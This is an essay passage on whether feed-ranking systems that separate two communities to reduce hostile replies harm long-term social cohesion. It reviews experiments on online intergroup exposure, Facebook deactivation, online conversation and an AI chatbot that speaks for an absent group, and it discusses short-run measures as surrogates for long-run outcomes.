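Even a well-designed goal needs someone with the right to set it. The operators understand the software, but the residents didn't elect them, and the operators benefit from a quiet platform. The city government has more authority, but it runs the police, so it would be deciding how many people read complaints about itself. A vote among users would let northerners, who outnumber southerners four to one, remove a subject they would prefer not to hear about.

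Ovadya and Thorburn describe mini-publics, panels of randomly selected citizens who discuss a policy with trained facilitators. Ireland has used them for abortion law and France for climate policy. The city could convene one with equal numbers from each community and ask the panel to set the goal and review it every year. The panel would need access to the platform's records. Otherwise, it could approve a goal of "less hostility" without learning that the system was meeting that goal by hiding complaints.

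Another option is to let users decide for themselves. People already mute and block accounts, and few would say that a resident owes every stranger attention. A resident who mutes an account does so knowingly, chooses which account to mute and can reverse the choice, and the mute affects only that resident's feed. None of these conditions holds when a ranking system secretly separates people, and those whose posts go unseen may take the lack of response to mean that nobody cares.

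A user's choice counts as consent only if the label describes what the setting does. "See fewer insults" would be accurate for a filter that ranks insults lower. In the city where posts from the other community fell from one in five to one in fifty, an accurate label would be "see almost nothing from the other community". Some residents would still choose that setting, and letting someone do so after a frightening week would be reasonable.

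Even with individual choice, southerners would lose most of the audience they need for their complaints if most northerners chose to hide posts about the police. The southerners wouldn't have consented to this, but they could see that the setting existed and ask their neighbours to switch it off, which they couldn't do about a hidden change. The operators would also have to choose a default for people who never open the settings, so they would still be deciding for many residents.

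### Why declining to choose is also a choice

Ovadya and Thorburn argue that every system that directs people's attention rewards or punishes, to some extent, attempts to build understanding across divides. This would still be true of a platform that responded to these objections by having no goal for conflict. If it went back to a formula like X's, an angry reply would again count as much as a friendly one. If it listed posts by date, it would favour whoever posted most often, whether that was a shopkeeper or a militia's press office.

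Some critics object that bridging tries to influence a population and may not respect people's agency. Proponents reply that a similar complaint might apply to any system that allocates attention, and that companies rarely examine engagement-based ranking as carefully before they introduce it. This is a good answer to the view that leaving the feed alone would be neutral. It gives operators a reason to choose their goal openly, but it doesn't show that the goal should be low conflict.

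Affecting conflict is also different from optimizing to reduce it. A list of posts ordered by date may spread some quarrels and bury others, but a system with the goal of reducing hostile replies searches for ways to do it.

Choosing a measure also involves a value judgement. Ovadya and Thorburn mention a study in which an intervention reduced people's animosity towards the other party but increased their support for violence against it. An operator who tracked only animosity would have considered the intervention a success.

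The operators could adopt a narrower goal, such as reducing threats and calls for violence, and leave ordinary anger alone. They could also publish how much reach each community's posts about public bodies gain or lose after a ranking change, and compare that with events outside the platform. If complaints about searches disappear from northern feeds while police record as many searches as before, the fall in hostile replies is no evidence that relations have improved.

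## Whether seeing the other group online works like contact

If posts about police searches disappear from northern feeds, northerners may lose a chance to understand their southern neighbours, or they may only lose something to be angry about. This depends on how reading the other community's posts affects people. If it works like playing on a mixed football team, a feed that separates the communities gradually reduces goodwill. If it has no effect on attitudes, separation does little harm except to people with a complaint. If it drives people further apart, as in the opinion models with repulsion, separation would improve attitudes as well as the conflict score.

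Researchers have tested this by changing what people see, having them leave a platform, and getting them to talk to each other. Seeing the other group without talking to them has mostly had effects close to zero, in both directions, while conversation has had much larger effects.

### Following the other side's accounts and news

The main field evidence for repulsion comes from a Twitter experiment reported in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018). In October 2017 the researchers surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later they offered a random selection of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organizations and non-profit groups on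 the other side of politics. To check that people were reading, the researchers paid up to $18 more for weekly quizzes about the posts.

Participants also answered ten policy questions before and after the month, which placed them on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Republicans who got the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative than those who didn't, or about 0.11 standard deviations. Democrats moved 0.02 points in the liberal direction, which could easily be chance.

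Bail and colleagues also give a much larger estimate of 0.60 points for Republicans who answered every quiz question correctly. Only 53 of the 316 Republicans with an offer did so, and the larger number comes roughly from taking the average effect on all 316 and assigning it to those 53:

0.12 ÷ (53 ÷ 316) ≈ 0.7

(The published estimate is a little lower because the statistical model adjusts for other differences.) This calculation assumes that the account had no effect on people who read only some of its posts. It probably had some effect on them, so the smaller figure is safer.

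The result is also weaker evidence about hostility than it may seem, because the scale measured opinions on policy. A Republican could become surer about cutting taxes without liking Democrats any less. Bail and colleagues couldn't identify the cause of the shift. It could have been that the account reposted prominent people and organizations, who tend to be more polarized than ordinary voters, or that it put more politics in people's feeds. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) offers repulsion as a possible explanation, but its model treats the two sides alike, so it can't account for the difference between Republicans and Democrats.

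A few months later, Levy (2020), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, ran a larger trial on Facebook in which participants had to do less. After 37,494 Americans completed a survey, Levy randomly assigned them to see an offer to subscribe to up to four liberal news outlets (such as MSNBC), an offer to subscribe to up to four conservative ones (such as Fox News), or no offer. Levy neither paid people to subscribe nor sent reminders. About half of those who saw an offer subscribed to at least one outlet, and their feeds then worked as usual.

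About two months later, 17,635 people took a second survey. Those who had received an offer from the opposing side scored 0.03σ lower on an index of affective polarization than those who had received one from their own side. Among people who subscribed, Levy estimates the difference at 0.06σ, which is equivalent to narrowing the thermometer gap between the parties by about 1 degree. Opinions on issues and politicians didn't measurably change, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a large shift.

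Levy's result partly conflicts with Bail and colleagues', since opposing news didn't push anyone's opinions away. The difference may come from the sources, because a news report is usually milder than a politician's post, or from the quizzes, which gave people a reason to read things they would have skipped. The two trials don't conflict on feelings, because Bail and colleagues didn't measure feelings as their main outcome.

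Levy mainly compared people offered opposing news with people offered friendly news, so some of the gap could come from friendly outlets making their readers more hostile. A comparison with people offered neither suggests that opposing news accounted for most of the gap, but more of that group completed the second survey, so this comparison is less reliable.

The trial also provides some evidence about how a real feed handles posts from the other side. A browser extension recorded the feeds of a smaller group, and Facebook showed them substantially fewer posts from opposing outlets than from like-minded ones. Part of that gap could reflect how many outlets people subscribed to or how often they used Facebook, but Levy found that the algorithm supplied fewer opposing posts even among people who had subscribed to the outlets. Levy thinks the algorithm was probably matching posts to people's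 interests, so it narrowed what they saw without being given a target for reducing conflict.

### Changing the mix of an ordinary feed

Political leaders and news outlets are a small part of most feeds, which also contain friends, hobby groups and local pages. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) changed this wider mix for 23,377 consenting American users. For three months around the 2020 election, Facebook cut what they saw from friends, pages and groups on their own political side by about a third. They saw more from the other side and less uncivil language. None of eight preregistered measures of attitudes changed detectably, including affective polarization, political extremity and belief in false claims.

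One reason may be that the trial changed little of the political content people saw. Andy Guess, a member of the research team, told Grossmann (2023) in *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* that a typical user got just over half of their posts from like-minded sources, and that less than 7% of what people saw was political news or information. If like-minded sources write about politics as often as others do, 100 posts contain three or four political ones from the user's own side, and cutting those by a third removes about one.

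Guess also pointed out that three months is short compared with the decade or more that some participants had spent on Facebook, and that people get much of their information from television, colleagues and friends. In a companion trial, Facebook and Instagram showed people the newest posts first. That also reduced the share of posts from like-minded sources and again had no clear effect on attitudes.

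These trials all concern political parties. A more direct test of contact theory would change how often people see members of another ethnic group, whatever those members post about. Le Forestier, Page-Gould and Chasteen did this in *Can intergroup contact on social media improve intergroup relations?* (2025). Across three studies with 646 participants, people who had more contact with another racial group on social media were less prejudiced and behaved better towards its members, and this held when the researchers followed people over time. But when they changed the racial mix of the accounts in participants' real Twitter feeds, they found no effect on attitudes or behaviour.

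The gap between those findings is a reason to be careful with surveys. *Getting connected*, for example, studied the followers of two Facebook pages that brought Israelis and Iranians together, most of whom would probably never meet in person. Those with more contact through the pages felt less prejudice, but the researchers acknowledge that the people who joined may already have liked the other country.

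These trials added exposure, but the operators of the imaginary city would reduce it by separating feeds. The contact experiments have the same limitation. The closest thing to a test of removal is having people leave the platform.

### What happens when people leave

In the United States, leaving Facebook seems to help slightly. In a trial published by Hunt Allcott and colleagues in 2020, users who deactivated their accounts for a month became a little less polarized in their views on political issues. Their feelings about the other party also improved slightly, but the change was not statistically significant.

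Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, expected a similar result in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats fought a war in the 1990s. They chose the week in July 2019 when the country commemorated the Srebrenica genocide, because people talk about the war much more then. They randomly assigned 556 Facebook users to leave the site for the week or stay on it, and 353 finished the study (159 who left and 194 who stayed).

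The people who left ended up colder towards other ethnic groups. They scored 0.24σ lower on an index that combined a feeling thermometer, social distance, willingness to cooperate and two other measures. The margin of error runs from about 0.03σ to 0.45σ, so the effect could be small. A drop of 0.24σ on the imaginary city's thermometer would lower the average rating by almost 5 degrees.

Leaving also reduced people's anxiety by 0.37 standard deviations, so anyone who had asked only how participants felt that week would have concluded that the break was good for them.

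### Why ties outside the platform matter

People who left Facebook most often told Asimovic and colleagues that they had spent more of their free time with friends and family. In a town where nearly everybody belongs to one ethnic group, that probably meant talking about the war with people from their own group. On Facebook they might at least have come across someone from another group, or seen a friend talking with one.

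To test this explanation, the researchers used census data to divide participants by how ethnically mixed their towns were. Leaving Facebook clearly worsened attitudes in the less mixed half but had no effect in the more mixed half. Three measures of diversity gave the same result.

Ties outside the platform could make this difference because they can continue when someone leaves it. For example, two residents each read 20 posts a week by members of the other community. One also deals with 20 of its members a week in person, at work and in shops, and the other meets none. If both leave the platform, the first loses half of their exposure and the second loses all of it.

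But this part of the Bosnian evidence is tentative. Asimovic and colleagues had not planned the comparison between towns, and a town's census figures are only a rough guide to whom a particular resident meets. More people dropped out of the group that had to leave Facebook, which could also have distorted the main result.

*Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* (Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker, 2023) repeated the experiment in Cyprus, another ethnically divided society, with a preregistered plan. This time there was no overall effect on attitudes towards the other group. Among the participants studied in 2021, however, the effect depended on how mixed people's offline networks were, as it had in Bosnia. That makes the role of offline ties more believable, but the pattern appeared in only part of the sample.

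A trial in France found an even smaller effect. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports that deactivating Facebook had essentially no effect on how people felt about other parties. Deactivation also did not change the gap between their ratings of citizens without an immigrant background and citizens with North African or other African backgrounds.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of seeing the other group online. People who leave Facebook also stop seeing their own side's attacks on the other group, and they spend the time on something else. In the United States, seeing fewer attacks might explain some of the improvement. In a Bosnian town where people belong to one group, the conversations that replaced Facebook may have been worse than what was on it.

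Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025) plan a much larger test in *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe*, in which people would reduce their social media use for two weeks. The abstract on the project's page, *Deactivation Experiment*, projects more than 8,000 participants in 23 countries and lists attitudes between groups among the four main outcomes. With that many countries, the researchers could examine whether reducing social media use does more harm where the groups live apart.

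### Talking to someone from the other side

Seven of the 41 preregistered experiments in Lowe's review arranged contact online. Their effects were on average about 0.25σ larger than those of the in-person experiments, which is three times the average effect of contact overall (0.08σ). The difference remained after Lowe accounted for how long the contact lasted and how soon afterwards researchers measured the outcomes.

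In a typical case, a Democrat chats with a Republican by text. Rossiter and Carlson's 2024 experiment, which Lowe describes, randomly assigned people either to discuss the 2020 election with a supporter of the other party or to write an essay about it alone. Three days later, those who had talked felt 0.36 standard deviations less animosity towards the other party. That would be about 7 degrees in the imaginary city, far more than any of the feed changes achieved.

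Because the comparison group wrote alone, some of the effect could come from having a conversation at all. A group that discussed the election with someone from their own party would help to separate this from the effect of talking with someone from the other party.

Lowe gives three possible reasons for the larger effects online. People may be less anxious typing to a stranger than sitting across a table from one, so the encounter goes better. Researchers may also run online experiments more carefully, with participants who pay closer attention to the conversation and the survey. Or participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Online conversation is a cheap and promising way to improve relations if the first reason is right, but if the third is right, part of the improvement exists only in the survey answers.

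A simpler explanation may be that a short talk improves feelings between parties more easily than feelings between castes or religions, whatever the medium. Six of the seven online experiments brought together supporters of rival parties, and Lowe's figures imply that the review contains only six experiments on parties. All of the party experiments therefore took place online, and nearly all the others took place in person. The online experiment about religion also found strong positive effects, which is some evidence against this explanation, though only from one study. Lowe suggests assigning people at random to meet online or in person, which would settle whether the medium matters if people in both conditions talked to the same kind of partner.

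Other evidence also favours interaction over viewing. *Opinion dynamics (2025)*, a review of research on how opinions spread, describes experiments in which affective polarization fell after people interacted in politically mixed groups and rose after they interacted in like-minded ones. *Social Media-Enabled Intergroup Contact* (Voronin, Abramova and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Germany of social media contact between Germans and Middle Eastern people. It reports that the benefits extended to a group that wasn't involved, as participants also expressed less harmful behaviour towards LGBTQIA+ people.

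*What can be achieved with online intergroup contact interventions?* notes that evaluations of real-world programmes have not consistently confirmed the benefits that earlier studies found. Someone in a chat experiment has agreed to take part, has one partner and knows what they are supposed to discuss. A resident who replies to a stranger under a news post has none of these advantages, and may be trying to impress neighbours who are reading.

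Lowe's generalization problem applies here too. The election experiment is encouraging because it measured animosity towards the whole party, but three days is too short to know whether the change lasted.

### AI systems that speak for the other side

Some communities share no language, and in others people are too nervous to talk. *GroupEnvoy* (Hata, Chujo and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot built to stand in for the absent group. The researchers first recorded three Chinese students in Japan discussing a plan for relations between students. A language model then used that discussion to speak for the Chinese students while Japanese students worked on their own plan.

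Nine Japanese students talked with the chatbot for 30 minutes in groups of three. Another eight read the same material in a document. All 17 rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how anxious they felt about dealing with Chinese students and how well they could see things from those students' point of view.

| Measure | Chatbot, before | Chatbot, after | Document, before | Document, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
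| Anxiety | 5.30 | 4.13 | 4.40 | 4.06 |
| Perspective-taking | 2.54 | 4.06 | 3.81 | 4.63 |

The chatbot had no statistically significant advantage over the document on any of the eight measures, though with 17 people the experiment could have detected only a very large one. Anxiety fell by 1.17 points with the chatbot and by 0.34 with the document, but the chatbot group started out more anxious, so it had more room to improve, and the two groups finished almost level.

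In the interviews, participants said they found the chatbot easier to approach than a person. One explained that "even if I said something inappropriate, the other party would not be hurt". This safety also had a drawback, because some students stopped trying to think about the Chinese students' point of view and left that to the chatbot. Several felt that they were getting a summary of a group, while those who read the document found it easier to imagine the individual students. Two suspected that the chatbot was too agreeable, and one of them thought this defeated the purpose of a conversation between cultures.

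Contact with an AI stand-in also goes only one way. A northerner might learn something from a chatbot that speaks for southerners, but no southerner would hear the reply. Hata and colleagues cite research in which members of less powerful groups benefited more from giving their perspective than from taking someone else's. The southerners who complained about police searches would need to know that an actual northerner had listened.

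AI can also help people talk to each other directly. Hata and colleagues describe an experiment in Afghanistan in which an AI facilitator joined live discussions between members of different ethnic groups. Prejudice and anxiety both fell. That design still requires a common language and people willing to join, but each side hears from the other. Hata and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which live online conversation had significantly larger effects than other kinds of indirect contact. Taking on the body of someone from another group in virtual reality had no significant effect by itself, so vividness alone doesn't seem to be enough.

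### People who avoid the other side's posts

Even if reading the other community's posts would help, residents may not read them. In *Outgroup Avoidance*, Weiss, Siegel and Scacco worked in Jerusalem with a Jewish–Palestinian organization that translates local Facebook posts between Arabic and Hebrew. For 14 days, they placed at least one post a day about Palestinian life in the feeds of Jewish Israelis in the west of the city. The participants didn't change their attitudes towards Palestinians, and afterwards they engaged slightly less with Palestinian content than people who hadn't seen the posts.

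This is a mild kind of repulsion, since people turned away from the posts without becoming more hostile towards the group. The researchers think many participants avoided engaging with the posts, which would also explain why the posts had so little effect.

Residents of East and West Jerusalem posted about very different things. On public pages from East Jerusalem neighbourhoods, about one post in five referred to the occupation, and common subjects included demolitions, restrictions on movement and clashes. On West Jerusalem pages, where people wrote about apartments, concerts and lost property, fewer than one post in 100 mentioned Palestinians, violence or the conflict. Posts that crossed from east to west could therefore be unwelcome, even though they described the conditions that residents of the west had the most to learn about.

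In a second study, Weiss and colleagues let Jewish Israelis choose which residents' posts to read. Many avoided posts by Palestinians, especially people who were more prejudiced, religious or right-wing. They gave reasons such as discomfort, anger, distrust of the source and a belief that relations wouldn't improve anyway. A third study tested six ways to influence this choice. Paying people worked, labels showing that posts had been fact-checked helped slightly, and the other approaches had no clear effect.

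An ordinary feed would make this avoidance harder to overcome. If the most prejudiced residents scroll past the other community's posts, the ranking system will show them fewer, and the people with the most to gain will get the least exposure. Levy's trial suggests that this isn't inevitable, at least between American parties, because people often followed opposing news from their feeds to the outlet's website.

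People may also refuse a connection because of who is asking. For *Racial Minorities Face Discrimination From Across the Political Spectrum*, researchers created Black and White accounts with different politics and had them follow 5,951 Twitter users who didn't know about the study. They found racial discrimination in willingness to form ties among users on both political sides. A platform that suggests more contacts from the other community can't assume that both people will want to connect.

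### Hostility, reciprocity and other contact

The effect of exposure can reverse depending on how hostile the posts are and how tense the society already is. *When Facebook Is the Internet* (Tähtinen, 2021) uses a sudden change in Facebook's availability in Myanmar, along with differences in mobile coverage, to estimate its effect on conflict. On average, access to Facebook reduced conflict, but the results suggest that inflammatory posts may have escalated it in areas where ethnic tensions were particularly high.

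Reducing hostility in people's feeds doesn't guarantee better attitudes either. The trials that moved hostile political posts down people's feeds improved feelings slightly, but Nyhan and colleagues also reduced uncivil language and found no change. Perhaps the reduction was too small or affected posts that had little to do with the other party.

The effect of seeing a post from the other group also depends on what its writer says. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization (2026)*, Democrats' affective polarization was about 4 points lower when someone from the other party agreed than when that person disagreed, but Republicans' was only half a point lower. Agreement had a more consistent effect on how far apart people thought the parties were on the issues, lowering it by 8 to 10 points in both parties. A feed that shows only the other side's fiercest disagreements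 therefore leaves out the posts most likely to correct an exaggerated picture of that side.

Conversation may have a much larger effect than viewing because each person can answer and be heard. This reciprocity also lets people treat each other as equals. In a Mexican experiment that Lowe describes, people spent ten minutes answering trivia questions and talking with a supporter of a rival party. Some learned that both partners' answers would count equally towards a reward, and others that only one partner's would. Both groups behaved more tolerantly immediately afterwards, but the effect lasted only for those who took part as equals.

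Asimovic and colleagues note that status differences are harder to see online, so people may feel more equal there than face to face. But users of ordinary social media rarely share a goal or need each other's help. A page where both communities organize repairs to a shared park would come closer to contact than a feed that shows them each other's opinions about the mayor, even if the feed got many more views.

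The Bosnian and Cypriot results suggest that separating feeds would also harm some residents more than others. Northerners who work with southerners might hardly notice, because they could still ask a colleague about an alarming rumour. In an all-northern district, the feed might be the only place where residents hear from a southerner. Before separating feeds across the city, the operators could check this by asking residents how often they deal with the other community offline and comparing the effects of a small trial in mixed and single-community districts. A citywide average could show no harm even if residents who depended on the platform for contact had become much more hostile.

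## Whether short-run readings predict long-run cohesion

Suppose the operators run such a trial for three months, and residents with separate feeds finish it calmer and slightly warmer towards the other community. If the operators used these results to decide about the next ten years, they would be assuming that people react to exposure in the tenth year much as they do in the first month. But where researchers have taken both early and late measurements, the two often differ.

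### First reactions that soften

In an experiment that placed Spanish speakers at American commuter stations, other passengers' reactions depended on when they answered a follow-up survey. Ryan Enos, a political scientist, chose nine stations in mostly white suburbs of Boston. At each station, he picked two rush-hour trains that ran close together and randomly selected one to have a pair of native Spanish speakers waiting on the platform every working day for two weeks. The pairs didn't know what the study was about and weren't told to talk to anyone. Green explains in *Attitudes Towards Immigrants Among Boston-area Commuters* that half of the passengers took the survey after three days and the other half after ten.

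After three days, passengers who had shared a platform with the Spanish speakers were more likely than the others to want less immigration. They were also more likely to oppose letting people stay who had entered the country illegally but had no criminal record. After ten days the differences were smaller but in the same direction.

The Journalist's Resource's *Testing exclusionary attitudes toward immigrants* quotes the study's conclusion that "repeated long-term exposure to an outgroup can mitigate initial negative reactions", but the exposure lasted only two working weeks. Two readings suggest that the hostility was fading, but they can't show whether it would have disappeared, and with only nine pairs of trains, some of the difference could be chance. The survey questions were about immigration policy, and passengers' views on that can change without affecting whether they would trust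 or help the people on the platform.

*Humans adapt to social diversity over time* (Ramos, Bennett and colleagues, 2019) looked for a similar pattern over years. The study combined three series of international surveys covering more than 100 countries. It measured religious diversity as the chance that two randomly chosen residents belong to different religious groups. The outcome was quality of life, an index of happiness, life satisfaction and self-rated health.

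Quality of life tended to fall when diversity rose within a country, but countries that were more diverse on average were no worse off than the rest. Ramos and colleagues treat the first result as the short-term effect of diversity and the second as the long-term effect. In further analyses, the negative link disappeared after four, six or eight years, depending on the survey.

The comparison between countries is a rough substitute for following one country over time. Ramos and colleagues adjusted for national wealth and inequality, but a country that has been diverse for centuries may also have had centuries to develop courts and customs that keep the peace.

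One European survey also asked about trust and about contact between groups. This let the researchers split the link between diversity and quality of life into separate paths:

| Path from religious diversity to quality of life | Diversity change over 2 years | Diversity change over 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Through lower trust | −0.496 | −0.126 |
| Through contact, including contact that raises trust | about 0.10, but unclear | 0.052 |
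| All paths together | −0.395 | −0.073, not clearly different from zero |

Ramos and colleagues conclude that contact gradually makes up for the early loss, but their results only partly support this. The path through contact is small over both periods, and nearly all the improvement comes from the negative path through trust, which shrinks by about three quarters. Contact may have helped trust recover in ways the model doesn't capture, but people may also just have got used to their new neighbours. Trust is the study's closest measure of cohesion, and the negative path through it was still statistically significant over 12 years.

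In a later presentation, *The impact of social diversity on wellbeing and health*, Ramos, Bennett and colleagues (2021) warn that studying only the short term can make diversity look worse than it is. Their short term is two years, four times as long as the six-month feed trial.

### Brief exposure that leaves a mark

Hostility doesn't always fade with time. In 2015 and early 2016, huge numbers of refugees crossed from Turkey to the nearest Greek islands. Some islands received more than five arrivals per resident, while others slightly farther away received none. Most refugees took a ferry to Athens within a day, so islanders had little chance to get to know them.

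Researchers phoned 2,070 islanders in early 2017, almost a year after refugee arrivals had nearly stopped. Islands near Turkey had voted much like the others before the crisis, so comparing islands by their distance from the Turkish coast was reasonably fair. People on islands that had received refugees were 0.24 standard deviations more hostile to asylum seekers. They were also 14 percentage points less likely to promise part of a €100 raffle prize to the UN refugee agency. Lowe cites this study as an example of harm from contact under poor conditions.

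The islanders had also seen public services collapse and rubbish pile up, and the survey can't separate their reaction to the refugees from their reaction to the chaos. It took place only once, so it can't show whether hostility was rising or falling. It also measured feelings about people who had mostly left, not cohesion among people who go on living together.

The outcome may depend on whether exposure leads to contact. *The Immigrant Next Door* (Bursztyn, Chaney and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2021 study by Steinmayr in which brief exposure to refugees raised the far-right share of the vote, while sustained contact lowered it. A feed could keep people at the exposure stage indefinitely. Someone could scroll past strangers from the other community every day for ten years without ever having a conversation with any of them.

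The benefits of contact may also appear late. *Building Social Cohesion Through Intergroup Contact* evaluates the National Citizen Service, a British programme that brings together teenagers from different backgrounds, and reports no direct improvement in relations between groups immediately afterwards. Another evaluation, by Laurence, had found a small improvement four to six months after the programme. The effects may take time to develop, but the results could also differ because the two evaluations studied different participants.

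### Effects measured decades later

Brown, Enos and colleagues (2021), in *Childhood cross-ethnic exposure predicts political behavior seven decades later*, used the 1940 US census to identify next-door neighbours. Census workers went from door to door, so households listed consecutively were usually neighbours. The researchers then matched about 700,000 white boys and young men in the census to voter registers from 2005, 2009 and 2017 in three states.

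Men who had lived next door to a Black family in 1940 were more likely to be registered Democrats. The difference was 1.5 to 4.2 percentage points in the earlier registers and 2.8 to 5.3 points in 2017. The smaller figures compare men from the same small area, so the kind of neighbourhood is less likely to explain the result. Within such areas, a Black family two doors away made no detectable difference, so personal contact is a plausible explanation.

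More liberal parents might have been more willing to live next to a Black family and might also have raised more liberal sons. The link remained among families who had lived in the same home for at least five years, and after the researchers adjusted for how people in the household head's occupation tended to vote. It is still an association, and it covers only white men who lived long enough to appear in the registers.

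Party registration is also an indirect sign of cohesion. In the United States it correlates with racial attitudes, but it doesn't show whether these men trusted their Black neighbours or were trusted by them. Where the men later lived is a more concrete measure of how groups live together, and early exposure had no visible effect on it. Men who had a Black neighbour in 1940 didn't go on to live in areas with larger Black populations.

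Kareem Haggag told the American Economic Association that contact between groups seemed most likely to change attitudes durably in the formative years. He, Stephen Billings and Eric Chyn had studied whether the racial mix of elementary and middle schools affected pupils' party affiliation later in life. If he is right, the same change to a feed might have longer-lasting effects on a 13-year-old than on a 50-year-old, and a trial limited to adults would miss this.

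Bursztyn and colleagues studied communities that had been in the United States for generations. Immigrants tend to settle wherever jobs are plentiful when they arrive, so the timing of each group's arrival helps predict where its descendants live now. Using these predictions reduced the risk of mistaking a county's existing friendliness for an effect of its immigrants.

One study found that White Americans gave more to disaster relief in a country if more people with roots there lived nearby. The study estimates that White Americans in the average county would have made 51% fewer donations to Haiti after its 2010 earthquake if there had been no Haitian community in the United States.

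The data on Arab Muslims were much richer. If one county had about 2.7 times as many residents of Arab ancestry as another, its White, non-Muslim residents would feel about 0.14 standard deviations warmer towards Arab Muslims. They would also be more likely to have an Arab Muslim friend, neighbour or workmate, know more about Islam, and be less likely to support Donald Trump's proposed ban on Muslims entering the country. Their attitudes towards other minorities didn't seem to change.

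Friendships and working relationships are part of cohesion, so this is some of the best evidence that living near another group can improve relations over decades. Donations to a distant country are a weaker sign, since a person can donate abroad and still avoid Arab Muslim neighbours. The evidence that social norms against Islamophobia changed was also weaker than the evidence that private feelings did. These measures came from the majority, so they don't show whether Arab Muslims trusted their neighbours.

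The effect on donations came from people born in the United States to families with foreign roots. Once Bursztyn and colleagues accounted for them, having more first-generation immigrants nearby made no clear difference. Either the effect builds up over time, or people who grew up in the country are better able to connect the two groups. In both cases, researchers measuring the effect soon after the first families arrived would probably have found little.

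These communities stayed long enough for the benefits to appear, which isn't guaranteed. Bursztyn and colleagues cite research in which immigration increased support for laws against further immigration. Ramos and colleagues warn that politicians can use the difficult early years to build support for nationalism. An early reaction can therefore change the long-run outcome if it leads voters or platform operators to end the exposure before relations have time to improve.

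### Gains that disappear

Early readings can also be too optimistic. In *Does Integration Change Gender Attitudes?*, Dahl, Kotsadam and Rooth (2021) randomly assigned women to some squads in the Norwegian army and kept others all male. Squads usually had six recruits, who trained together and shared a room for eight weeks.

By the end of that time, 52% of men in all-male squads thought mixed teams did at least as well as single-sex ones, and men in mixed squads were 14 percentage points more likely to think so. Men in mixed squads were also 8 points more likely to say men and women should share housework equally, and they went on to military jobs with more women.

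The differences in attitudes had disappeared six months into the men's service, by which time the army had moved them into new squads. Official records from later years showed no sign that men from mixed squads chose studies or workplaces with more women. Dahl and colleagues conclude that the exposure probably has to continue for the effects to last.

Official records make this a stronger test than most, because people are less likely to make career choices out of politeness than to give polite answers on a survey. But these men had grown up with mothers, sisters and female classmates, so they were learning to work with women in a new setting, while a northerner in the imaginary city may never have spoken to a southerner.

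Early results can also fail to show which of two programmes will have a lasting effect. In the Mexican trivia experiment, both kinds of contact increased tolerance on the first day, but only the equal-status kind had a lasting effect. Lowe suggests that the conditions of contact may matter more for how long an effect lasts than for how large it is at first. The experiment measured tolerance after a ten-minute task, so it provides little evidence about cohesion across a society.

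Early results sometimes do predict later ones. In Afghanistan, a job-training programme gave locals more than 300 hours with migrants but had no effect on how the locals treated or felt about them, and there was still no effect eight months later. Bursztyn and colleagues list other studies in which the effects of contact lasted a long time. But nobody can yet tell reliably from an early result which of these patterns will follow.

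### What an early measure has to capture

In statistics, a surrogate is an early measurement used in place of a later outcome. For example, researchers testing a drug might record blood pressure after three months rather than wait ten years to count strokes. This works if the drug affects strokes only by changing blood pressure, and if the researchers know how blood pressure affects strokes. If the drug also makes blood clot more easily, patients could end up with lower blood pressure and more strokes.

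For hostile replies to work as a surrogate for cohesion, a change to the feed must affect cohesion only by changing the number of hostile replies. A filter that ranks insults lower might roughly meet that condition. Cutting exposure between communities doesn't, because residents also lose touch with acquaintances on the other side and have fewer chances to meet anyone new. Those losses can reduce cohesion without changing the number of hostile replies.

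In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri describe a theory of escalation in which personal ties help counter stereotypes, and people turn to harsher words and actions where there are fewer such ties. They also argue that recent platform trials can't rule out a role for social media in escalation. Those trials measured average users over short periods, while escalation is slow, depends on which posts bring their writers attention, and often draws in especially vulnerable people.

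Separation might also do harm unrelated to ties. In two laboratory experiments, researchers randomly assigned people to segregated or mixed arrangements. Segregation changed how people saw each other and made them more biased in decisions that cost money, even when the amount of contact was the same. Separate feeds may not have this effect, since residents can't see the separation.

Past data could hide the problem. Suppose that for ten years, districts with fewer hostile replies have also had more trust a year later. This might be because residents of those districts have many friends in the other community, and friends are polite to each other. A system that reduced hostile replies by weakening those friendships would then remove the reason that fewer hostile replies predicted more trust.

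### Adding up the two paths

The effect of a feed change on cohesion can be written as the sum of a path through calmer feeds and a path through lost ties:

$$\text{total effect} = h \times b + t \times c$$

Here $h$ is the change in the number of hostile encounters per resident, and $b$ is the effect of one more hostile encounter on cohesion. Similarly, $t$ is the change in the number of ties to the other community, and $c$ is the effect of one more tie on cohesion. Hostile encounters are an adequate surrogate for cohesion only if $t \times c$ is zero.

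In an example with invented numbers, the operators measure cohesion by a trust score from 0 to 100. Each hostile encounter lowers a resident's score by 0.1 points. Separate feeds spare each resident 30 such encounters a year, which keeps trust 3 points higher than it would otherwise be. Each tie to the other community adds 2.5 points. Residents lose these ties slowly, because old acquaintances drift apart over years.

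| Time since the feeds separated | Ties lost per resident | Calmer feeds | Lost ties | Total effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.4 | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 years | 2.0 | +3 | −5 | −2 |

An operator who counted hostile encounters would see the same success in every row. Asking residents about trust would be better, but a survey at six months would still find an improvement, so even this measure can mislead operators who use it too early.

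Now suppose the operators instead introduced a filter that removed 20 hostile encounters a year without residents losing any ties. Trust would be 2 points higher throughout. Separate feeds would do better on the conflict score, with 30 fewer hostile encounters rather than 20, and trust would be equal under the two policies in a six-month survey. After five years, trust would be 4 points higher with the filter than with separate feeds.

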